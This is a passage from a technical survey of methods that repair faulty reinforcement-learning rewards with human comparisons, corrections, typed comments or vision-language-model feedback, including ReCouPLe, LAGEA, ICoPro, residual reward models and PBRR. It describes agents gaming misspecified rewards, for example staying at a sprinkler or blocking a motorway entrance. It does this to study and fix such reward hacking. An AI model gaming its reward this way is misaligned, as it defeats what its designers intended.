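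In the corresponding experiment, the larger cube was always red while the reward model learned the picking task, and the colours were then swapped for the test. The model ranked 60 percent of the new pairs correctly when trained on comparisons alone, and 82 percent when also given reasons. Using sixteen different wordings of the reason raised this to 87 percent. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, the model still ranked 78 percent correctly.

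So the method handles varied wording and missing reasons well. How well it handles wrong reasons is less clear, because a program wrote all the reasons, and in this experiment they all named size, the true cause of the preference. A person who objects to lane changes but blames the speed would lead ReCouPLe to learn a reward based on speed, as in ITERS.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compare two full trajectories on several criteria, including ones they describe in their own words, and the reward model takes the text of the criterion as an input. The reward model adds up scores that each depend on the trajectory so far, so it could penalize the tenth change of speed but not the first. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) use a language model to combine written feedback and rankings into a probability distribution over what the person might want.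 Their software then picks questions that reduce the remaining uncertainty.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead returns to a fixed set of reasons. One network predicts both the reward and the reasons that apply to the preferred clip. The method is also closer to ITERS because it trains the agent on the learned reward together with the task's own reward, so the feedback can change which policy is best.

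### Describing how the behaviour should change

People who explain why they prefer one of two trajectories may not say what would be better than both. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) instead show the person a single trajectory and ask how it should change. A typical answer is "move farther from the stove".

The software first has to learn what such sentences mean. It trains on pairs of recorded trajectories, each with a sentence that describes how trajectory B differs from trajectory A. If φ_A and φ_B are the embeddings of the trajectories and ψ is that of the sentence, training minimises

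−log [1 / (1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)))].

This is small when the sentence's embedding points from A towards B. When a person later comments on a trajectory, the software adds ψ to the trajectory's embedding, which gives the embedding of an imaginary, improved trajectory. The reward model then learns to prefer the imaginary trajectory to the real one, again using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The method also learns from comments the person could have made but didn't. Suppose the embedding consists of distance from the stove and speed, and the original trajectory is (0.2, 0.5). The comment about the stove adds (1, 0), giving (1.2, 0.5), whereas "move faster" would have given (0.2, 1.5). Since the person didn't ask for more speed, the reward should rank (1.2, 0.5) above both (0.2, 1.5) and the original.

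In two simulated tasks, the embeddings of new sentences and trajectories matched in direction 85 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About one sentence in six would therefore give the reward model the wrong direction.

Yang and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries with typed comments and 20 with comparisons, and half of them started with the comments. Comments took 11.3 percent less time per query than comparisons, including the typing, probably in part because people watched one trajectory instead of two. Comments also scored 23.9 percent higher on average in the survey. Nine people found comments time-efficient, and only one found comparisons time-efficient. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for comments.

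The software picked the trajectory with the highest learned reward from 32 recordings. The arm did not learn a new policy, so the study doesn't show whether an agent trained on this reward would exploit loopholes in it. Yang and colleagues built the training sentences from only three features (speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon) and had a language model rephrase them. They acknowledge that the method can't handle comments about objects absent from the training data.

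*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) improved how the software chooses trajectories. The software gives priority to trajectories where it can't predict the person's comment but the person is likely to be sure of it. In a study with ten new participants, this raised the survey scores by an average of 8.31 percent compared with random choice. In both versions, the software learns the whole reward from people's feedback, so there is no written reward whose best policy could change.

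### Typed comments on robot gestures

Some behaviour has no obvious written reward. *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Salim and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code for a humanoid robot's gestures during speech. In each of five rounds, 50 new participants watched videos of the gestures, rated each gesture from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity, and could add a typed comment such as "arms barely moved".

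The researchers turned the ratings into pairs of better and worse gestures and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to make the better ones more likely. They used a language model to condense the comments into one summary per gesture, then added the summaries and average ratings to GPT-4.1's prompt for the next round.

Ratings improved significantly between the first and last rounds on all three scales. For gestures of encouragement, relevance rose from 2.00 to 2.78. Expressiveness rose by 0.32 at most, and only about half of the final ratings were above 3. Prompts with the earlier feedback accounted for most of the improvement. Fine-tuning without these prompts made the model repeat the same four or five gestures for everything. Since the prompts contained both summaries and ratings, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the comments.

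In the second round, GPT-4.1 misinterpreted feedback in a different way. Some participants had criticised the arm movements, and the model nearly eliminated those movements. It had identified the right body part but applied the criticism far too broadly. The same could happen to a passenger who types "stop changing lanes" but means only the needless changes.

### Feedback written by vision-language models

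A vision-language model can also take the person's place and write the feedback itself. In Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, a small model of this kind reviews each of a robot's attempts. It receives several frames, the task instruction, a list of error types and notes on recent attempts, and it returns a short diagnosis in a fixed format. Trained networks then measure how closely each camera image matches the diagnosis, a value ψ_t between −1 and 1. The robot earns extra reward when the match improves:

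w tanh[(γψ_{t+1} − ψ_t) / τ].

The tanh function squeezes its input into the range −1 to 1, and τ sets how strongly. The weight w is larger around moments that seem decisive. A similar term rewards progress towards the goal.

Chowdhury and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping, but the squeezing removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. For example, without discounting and with τ and w set to 1, if the match rises by 0.5 in each of two steps and then falls by 1 in one step, the plain differences add up to 0, as the theorem requires. After squeezing, the two rises earn 0.462 each and the fall loses 0.762, a net gain of 0.16. A robot could collect this gain repeatedly by approaching slowly and retreating fast. The software also applies the extra reward only at steps where the task is still unsolved, which is another reason the terms don't cancel. The best policy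 may therefore change, although the weight of the extra reward shrinks as the robot succeeds more often.

The extra reward helped. With SAC as the learner, the average success rate on ten robot-arm tasks was 80 percent with fixed goals and 70.4 percent with random goals, compared with 76 and 64.6 percent for the best earlier method. On a second set of four tasks, the success rate was 51.7 percent, compared with 44.2 percent for the best earlier method. Chowdhury and colleagues report relative gains of 5.3, 9 and 17 percent, which equal 4, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points.

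Chowdhury and colleagues also let the vision-language model write freely instead of filling in the fixed format. Average success over six tasks fell from 98.9 to 78.9 percent. Most of this drop came from one task, pressing a button, where success fell from 93 to 10 percent, and three tasks showed no difference. They attribute the drop to verbose and ambiguous text. That is a plausible problem for a model with 3 billion parameters, but the result provides little evidence about whether people should write freely.

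Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, kept the guarantee. Their vision-language model sees two images of the robot and a one-sentence description of the goal. It describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then picks the one closer to the goal. Only this choice enters the training, and the description is discarded. A network r learns from the choices, and the potential of a state is

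Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r(s))),

or 0 where an episode ends. The agent receives the usual potential-based term on top of the written reward, so the best policy stays the same however poor the choices are. After each update of Φ, the software relabels the replay buffer.

The models often chose poorly. Across seven tasks, they picked the right image 48 to 75 percent of the time, while always picking the first image would have been right 49.5 percent of the time. One of the two models chose the second image in at least 80 percent of cases, regardless of which image was second. Even so, shaping sped up learning in the five tasks where the choices were better than chance. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the learned values as the reward in tasks that have no written reward. Müller and Kudenko added the written reward to it for a fair comparison, but it still did worse than an agent without shaping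 in some tasks.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. When 60 percent of the program's choices were correct, the agent learned faster than without shaping, and greater accuracy helped further. When every choice was wrong, the agent learned more slowly at first but still came to pursue the written reward.

The same guarantee prevents correct feedback from repairing a wrong written reward. In the grid task, spinning would remain the best policy.

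### Human and model feedback

The experiments differ in who gives the feedback, which learner uses it and whether there is a written reward to overrule:

| Method | Who gives the feedback | What learns from the reward or feedback | Can the written reward's best policy change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREDILECT | People | PPO | No written reward |
| ReCouPLe | A program | Learner trained on recorded data | No written reward |
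| Comparative language | People | Selection among recorded trajectories | No written reward |
| Robot gestures | People | GPT-4.1 | No written reward |
| LAGEA | Vision-language model | SAC | Yes |
| Potential-based shaping by Müller and Kudenko | Vision-language model | SAC | No |

None of these experiments gave one agent people's reasons and another agent a model's reasons for the same task, so they can't show whose reasons teach better. Müller and Kudenko compared their models' choices with measured distances, not with people's choices. Their models did no better than chance at judging which of two images showed a door further open, a difference most people could probably see at once. However, a model can judge thousands of image pairs without fatigue affecting its answers, and the better models of late 2026 would probably make fewer such mistakes.

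Accuracy matters less if the aim is to correct a reward. The vision-language models in these experiments judge behaviour against a written goal description, such as "open a drawer". No such description includes a passenger's wish for the taxi to slow down while he drinks his coffee, and a model can only take that wish into account once he has told someone.

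## Repairing a faulty reward from comparisons and corrected actions, 2025 and 2026

People who can't say what is wrong with a trajectory may still be able to pick the better of two, or name the action the agent should have taken. Most later methods that share ITERS's aim collect this kind of feedback without asking for reasons. In one method from the same year as ITERS, the agent gives the reasons and the person checks them.

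### Checking the agent's own explanations

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) starts with a reward that an agent has learned from ranked trajectories. Such a reward can fit the rankings for the wrong reason. In the paper's example, dogs appear only with people in the recordings used to train a self-driving car. The car could have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, and any of these would fit the recordings.

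In the REVEALE method, the agent explains its reward in a recorded state by reporting the reward and a score for how much each feature contributed to it. If the score for "dog" is low, a tester rejects the explanation. The agent then explains the same state using another reward function that fits the data, and the tester picks the better explanation. The software uses these choices to rule out reward functions that fit the data but give bad explanations. The tester can discover the fault in a familiar scene, whereas an ITERS user would have to see the car ignore a dog on its own.

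When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each choice rules out on average half of the remaining reward functions, so seven choices would rule out more than 99 percent. This calculation assumes that the explanations point in random directions, which Mahmud and colleagues concede may not hold in practice. Their experiments used 64 choices for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks.

The experiments covered five small simulated tasks with 60 random seeds each. In one, the agent had to avoid lava that never appeared in its recordings. Its average reward rose from −7.72 to −2.50, the best possible, when the scores came from the gradient of the reward. But in the dog task, saliency maps, which give the size of a feature's effect but not its sign, lowered the average from −4.19 to −15.6, because the agent learned that dogs mattered but not whether to stop for them.

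The tester has to understand feature scores, and the analysis assumes the tester never makes a mistake. REVEALE also repairs a learned reward, so it doesn't test whether a person can overrule a reward that a developer wrote.

### Naming a better action

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine a written reward that may be wrong with corrections that may also be wrong. They expect the two to fail in different states, so that each can make up for the other. Their method, ICoPro, builds on Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and repeats three phases:

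1. **Data collection.** The agent acts for a while, and the software picks short segments of its behaviour, 10 steps long on a highway and 25 in Atari games. The person can choose a state in each segment and name a better action, or pass if every action was good.
2. **Finetuning.** The network trains only on the corrections collected so far, until it prefers the person's action in 98 percent of them.
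3. **Propagation.** The network trains on the written reward and the corrections together.

The corrections enter through a *margin loss*. If the person names action a* in state s, the loss is

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*),

where m(a) is 0 for a* and 0.05 for every other action. Suppose the Q-values are 0.50 for accelerating, 0.47 for changing lanes and 0.40 for slowing down, and the person names slowing down. With the margin, the first two values become 0.55 and 0.52, so the loss is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. It reaches zero only when slowing down leads every other action by 0.05. In EXPAND, by contrast, the loss for a "good" label ended at a tie.

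The difference matters when a correction contradicts the reward. In the simplified grid calculation, the update targets are −1 for stepping forward and 0 for turning. If the software samples a correction to step forward often enough, the value of stepping forward becomes −0.475 and the value of turning becomes −0.525, so the agent steps forward. People label at most 1 percent of the transitions, but each update in the propagation phase draws as many corrected states as ordinary transitions.

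Two other techniques spread the effect of a correction. Besides the usual one-step target, the network learns from a target that adds up the rewards over several steps, usually 20, so that changes in value reach earlier states faster. In states that nobody has corrected, the software treats the action preferred by a recent copy of the network as if a person had specified it. These *pseudo-labels* keep the network close to what it has just learned from the corrections.

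Like EXPAND, ICoPro corrects one agent and leaves the fault in the written reward for the next.

### What the corrections achieved

Jiang and colleagues used the same highway simulator as ITERS and wrote five rewards for it. All five penalised crashes, and two contained nothing else. Their simulated labeller was an agent trained on one of the five. In each segment, it corrected the learning agent's action that lost the most value according to the labeller's own Q-values. With 1,500 corrections over 150,000 steps, ICoPro came close to the labeller's driving whichever reward it used. Rainbow without corrections was unstable and often settled on worse behaviour.

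The Atari results are weaker evidence about faulty rewards than they appear. In Boxing, ICoPro scored 61.5 after 500,000 steps and 2,000 corrections, Rainbow scored 2.0, and the labeller scored 66.1. The labeller was a Rainbow agent trained for 10 million steps on the same reward that ICoPro received. The corrections therefore helped ICoPro catch up with a more experienced agent, but there was no fault in the reward for them to repair.

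Pseudo-labels and the finetuning phase mattered most in difficult games. In Hero, with the larger number of corrections, the score fell from 23,344 to 17,805 without pseudo-labels and to 8,398 without the finetuning phase. In the highway driving task, removing either made little difference.

To test how mistaken feedback affects ICoPro, Jiang and colleagues replaced some corrections with random actions. ICoPro still performed well when fewer than 25 percent were random. At 50 percent it did worse, but still much better than a labeller that acted at random half the time. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, a labeller that scored about −15 could teach an agent to score above 10. This is possible because the agent also learns from the written reward which corrections lead to lost points. When a labeller was this bad, though, more corrections could make the agent worse.

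People also trained agents in three tasks, with fewer than 500 corrections in each. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the score doesn't properly reward rescuing divers. The agent taught by a person rescued 3.2 divers per episode, compared with 1.9 for the agent taught by the simulated labeller, which trained for 46 times as many steps. This is the paper's best evidence that corrections can add something a reward leaves out.

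In the highway task, the only written reward was a penalty for crashing, and people's corrections taught the car to overtake at high speed. It averaged 29.0 on a scale from 19 to 30 and crashed in 22 percent of episodes. An agent that only imitated the same corrections was slower and crashed in 41 percent, so the written reward helped. But the car trained with both still crashed too often to meet the instructions, which were to drive as fast as possible without crashing.

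### Adding a learned correction to the reward

A correction to the reward itself can outlast the agent. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, learn one from comparisons of short segments. They write the reward for a step as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r'(s, a, r₀).

The *prior*, r₀, can be a formula written by a person, code written by a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. The *residual*, r', is a neural network trained on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula. The method extends PEBBLE, so it uses SAC as the learner and relabels the replay buffer after each change to the reward.

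Cao and colleagues rescale the prior to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they limit the residual to values between −1 and 1. This keeps training stable but limits what people can correct. The residual can reverse the ranking of two steps only if their prior values differ by less than 2. If the rescaled prior gives a loophole 3 more per step than the intended behaviour, comparisons can reduce the difference to 1 at best.

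Most of their priors were incomplete rather than misleading. One rewarded a robot arm for moving its hand closer to an object but not for doing anything with it. In tests on two tasks, agents trained on the prior alone succeeded at most 60 percent of the time, while those trained on the corrected reward reached 100 percent. The prior also reduced the need for feedback. When PEBBLE received 5 comparisons at a time instead of 50, its success rate fell below 60 percent, whereas residual models with a handwritten or language-model prior stayed at 85 percent or above.

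A prior also protects against mistaken answers. In a button-pressing task with 10 percent mistaken answers, an existing method succeeded 16 percent of the time without a prior and 98.8 percent of the time with a handwritten one. With 15 percent mistaken answers, the rates fell to 2.3 and 46 percent. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which amounts to 5 percent wrong answers because half of the random ones are right by chance.

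These answers came from a program. Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers answer 400 questions about a robot opening a window, and the residual model learned faster than PEBBLE. But the screen showed each segment's total reward above the video as a guide. The volunteers could have chosen the larger number without judging the robot's behaviour, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people's judgment can correct a reward.

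### Preference-based reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study rewards whose best policy is far from what the person wants. Their method, preference-based reward repair (PBRR), first appeared in October 2025, and they have since revised the paper. It also adds a correction, g, to the written reward:

r(s, a, s') = r_proxy(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s').

The correction can depend on the next state s' as well as on the state and the action. Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. The software records k trajectories from that policy and k from a *reference policy*, then asks the person to compare each trajectory from one policy with each from the other, which makes k² comparisons. It then refits g from scratch to all the comparisons so far.

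The reference policy may be an old controller, a set of simple rules or an imitation of a few demonstrations. It provides a contrast that may be missing among the agent's own trajectories. For example, if an agent only spins, its trajectories are all equally bad, and comparing two of them gives no information about walking.

A comparison alone leaves open how to correct the reward. Suppose two trajectories have returns of 5 and 3 under the written reward, and the person prefers the second. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this choice a probability of only 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12. Several corrections raise it to 0.88:

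| Total correction g | Return of the first | Return of the second | Probability of the person's choice | Comparison loss | Extra penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0 |
| −4 on the first | 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0 |
| +4 on the second | 5 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 16 |
| −2 on the first, +2 on the second | 3 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 4 |

The comparison loss, minus the logarithm of the probability, is the same for all three corrections. (The formula that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print lacks the minus sign.) The last column makes the difference. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, PBRR penalises the square of g on the preferred trajectory, so the cheapest repair is to lower the reward of the worse one. When the written reward ranks a pair correctly, PBRR penalises the square of g on both trajectories and so tends to leave them alone. In full, the loss is

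comparison loss + λ₁ × average of [g(A)² + g(B)²] over correctly ranked pairs + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)² over wrongly ranked pairs,

where g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along trajectory A. Both weights shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the comparisons can eventually override these preferences.

This loss is based on the assumption that faulty rewards are usually too high for some behavior, as the boat race's was for hitting targets, and can be repaired by lowering them there. ITERS relies on a stricter form of this assumption, since its penalty can only lower the reward.

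Lowering rewards also keeps the agent exploring. One test task is a small grid where the agent should water tomatoes but also earns reward at a sprinkler that makes them look watered. The reference policy waters only a few tomatoes. With the ordinary comparison loss, g raises the reward for the cells the reference policy visits, and the agent learns to copy that policy and ignore the other tomatoes. If g instead lowers the reward for the sprinkler, the unvisited tomatoes keep their reward, and the agent goes on to try them.

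This works less well for behaviour that the written reward undervalues. Suppose four options have written rewards of 10, 7, 5 and 3 and true rewards of 1, 6, 4 and 9, and the reference policy always chooses the third. In the first round the agent chooses the first option and loses the comparison, so PBRR lowers that option's reward. The agent then moves to the second option, which beats the reference, as the written reward predicted. PBRR therefore makes no further changes, and the agent never tries the fourth option, which is the best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this kind of failure.

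### Results on four reward-hacking tasks

The four test tasks come from earlier work on reward hacking, including that of Pan and colleagues:

| Task | Behaviour that the faulty reward encourages | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | Imitation of real governments | 6,241 |
| Glucose Monitoring | Saving money at the expense of a diabetic patient's health | Imitation of a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
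| Traffic Control | Blocking a motorway entrance so that the traffic already on the road moves fast | Imitation of a few runs of a driver model | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Staying at the sprinkler | Waters only some tomatoes | 361 |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated every comparison with a program that applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward, and they trained all agents with PPO. The main baselines were a residual reward model and a method that learned the reward from scratch, to which they also gave trajectories from the reference policy. Other baselines trained agents to stay close to the reference policy.

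After two updates, PBRR did substantially better than every rival method in three tasks, but in Traffic Control it only matched learning from scratch. By the end, it had matched or beaten every rival method in all four tasks, and its performance fluctuated less in three of them. Stability matters because a user without the true reward can't tell which round produced the best agent.

The main results average three runs, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later added six more for PBRR and the main competing methods. With nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each of these methods in at least one round in every task except Traffic Control. None of them was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun.

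Learning a reward from scratch failed in the tomato grid. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward gave the agent credit for entering any cell with a tomato, because trajectories that visited more of these cells had always been preferred. The true reward gives credit only for the first visit, but the agent stayed in one tomato cell and collected the learned reward repeatedly.

The residual reward model also did poorly, but because its comparisons included only trajectories from its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. Trajectories that passed more tomatoes on the way were preferred, so the model raised the reward along that route, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues had good results because their priors already led the robot towards the goal.

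That can't be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of a prior, so that it rewarded the opposite of progress, and their method still succeeded 100 percent of the time. The experiments differ in other ways too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced SAC with PPO, and short segments with whole trajectories, which give less information about which step was at fault. They also kept the limit on the size of the residual but do not mention rescaling the written reward to match. Their results show that residual reward models can fail on badly misspecified rewards, but don't isolate the cause.

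Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also chose the settings of the networks that learn g or the reward with the help of trajectories that no user would have, from an agent trained on the true reward. They did this both for repairing a reward and for learning one from scratch, so it gives PBRR no obvious advantage, but a real user might choose worse settings.

### Which parts of PBRR were necessary

An ablation tested the loss separately from the choice of trajectories to compare. With the ordinary comparison loss, PBRR was less stable and had a lower average return in all four tasks. When the other repair methods used PBRR's loss, they were still less efficient with comparisons than PBRR, except, again, in Traffic Control. The loss and the choice of trajectories therefore both contributed in most tasks. Removing only one of the two extra penalties hurt performance in Pandemic and Glucose Monitoring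 but not in the other two tasks.

Surprisingly, replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one left the results largely unchanged. The written reward mattered much more. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started from a random neural network instead of a written reward in the tomato grid, PBRR never came close to the best policy. They recommend learning from scratch when no informative reward is available. PBRR still worked with three written rewards that gave too little reward for good behaviour, although it needed more comparisons in the tomato grid.

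In the tomato grid, PBRR performed worse, as expected, when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the labeller's answers noisier. They halved its sensitivity to differences in return, so that a choice it would have got right 90 percent of the time was right only 75 percent of the time. Changing the sensitivity by about a tenth had no visible effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new agents on the finished reward, a test that ITERS still lacks. In Traffic Control, Pandemic and Glucose Monitoring, these agents, trained with new random seeds, came close to the best performance. Training for longer than in the repair rounds helped in Pandemic, but in Glucose Monitoring performance eventually declined, probably because the longer training let the agent find faults in the reward that no comparison had covered. They suggest training new agents for the same number of steps as in the repair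 rounds. This is sensible, but it means the repaired reward is reliable only for agents about as strong as those used to repair it.

### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the repaired agent does at least as well as the reference policy by the true reward. The conditions are demanding:

- The person makes no mistakes and judges trajectories by *regret*, how much each one loses compared with acting as well as possible.
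- The person compares every trajectory the agent can produce with every trajectory the reference policy can produce.
- The repaired reward agrees with all the comparisons, and the two extra penalties fade to zero.
- Training finds the best policy for the repaired reward, and this policy is the same as in the previous round.

Most of the proof compares the best policy for the repaired reward with the reference policy. The best policy has no regret under the repaired reward, so under that reward each of its trajectories ranks at least as high as any from the reference policy. Because the best policy hasn't changed since the last round, the person has already compared all these pairs. The repaired reward matches those comparisons, so the person must also have ranked the best policy's trajectories at least as high. Its average regret under the true reward is then no higher than the reference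 policy's, and its return is no lower.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing or that it will be the best one possible. In the example with four options, the agent stops at 6 when 9 was possible, and the guarantee still holds because the reference policy gets 4. With a random reference policy, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than chance. The experiments also violate several of the theorem's conditions, since the simulated labeller makes random errors and judges by total reward instead of regret.

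A second theorem shows that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly √T. It applies to a variant of PBRR that sometimes compares other pairs of policies to reduce uncertainty, and it assumes that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features. The agents in the four main tasks didn't use this variant, because finding the right pairs is impractical with neural networks.

### Marks, pairs and corrected actions

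Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods against ITERS. The closest thing to a shared test is the highway simulator, but the scores aren't comparable. ITERS users were supposed to object to frequent lane changes, while the reward that trained ICoPro's simulated labeller paid 0.2 for each one. The methods also differ in what they ask for:

| Method | Feedback | Amount in the tests | What else it needs | Learner |
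|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITERS | Marks with reasons | 3 to 123 marks per run, on average | Named features and a maximum length for marks | DQN |
| ICoPro | Better actions | Under 500 from people, 500 to 16,000 from programs | A short list of possible actions | Rainbow |
| Residual reward model | Choices between segments | 400 from people, up to 5,000 from a program in the main robot-arm tests | A prior that isn't too far wrong | SAC |
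| PBRR | Choices between trajectories | 361 to 6,241 per round | An informative written reward and a reference policy | PPO |

ITERS seems to require the least human effort by far. Gajcin and colleagues write that it needs "only a handful" of marked trajectories, but its users also have to watch 300 to 500 trajectories in a full run. In the tomato grid, PBRR's 361 comparisons per round involve only 38 trajectories, and it did well after two rounds, which would mean watching 76. In Pandemic, two rounds would mean 316 trajectories and 12,482 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' raters took three to five seconds to compare two-second clips. At that rate, the comparisons alone would take 10 to 17 hours, and judging 192 steps of lockdown policy surely takes longer.

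A person can mark bad behavior without having a good example, such as objecting to spinning without ever having seen the agent walk. A comparison can't express that both trajectories are bad, which is why PBRR depends on a reference policy for contrast. A corrected action immediately gives the agent an alternative, but the person has to know the right action in that state. A passenger on a jerky ride could mark the jerky stretch or choose the smoother of two rides, but would have more trouble naming the correct steering action at a given second.

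A mistaken comparison is easier to correct than a mistaken mark, because mark counts in ITERS never fall. PBRR refits g from scratch in every round and can raise or lower rewards, so later comparisons can outweigh an early mistake.

PBRR has no way to learn why the person preferred one journey to another. If the preferred journey had fewer lane changes and was also slower, g can penalise speed as easily as lane changes, and only further comparisons can separate the two. An ITERS user can select the right feature at once, but may also select the wrong one. Gajcin and colleagues never ran ITERS without reasons, and none of the comparison or correction methods was tested with reasons, so it is unknown how many comparisons or corrections a good reason would replace.

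The methods also differ in how much of the past the correction can use. ITERS's penalty depends on the last five to seven steps. PBRR's users see whole trajectories and can easily prefer the one with fewer lane changes. But g scores one transition at a time, so it can't single out the tenth lane change unless the state records the earlier ones. The residual reward model and ICoPro have the same limit.
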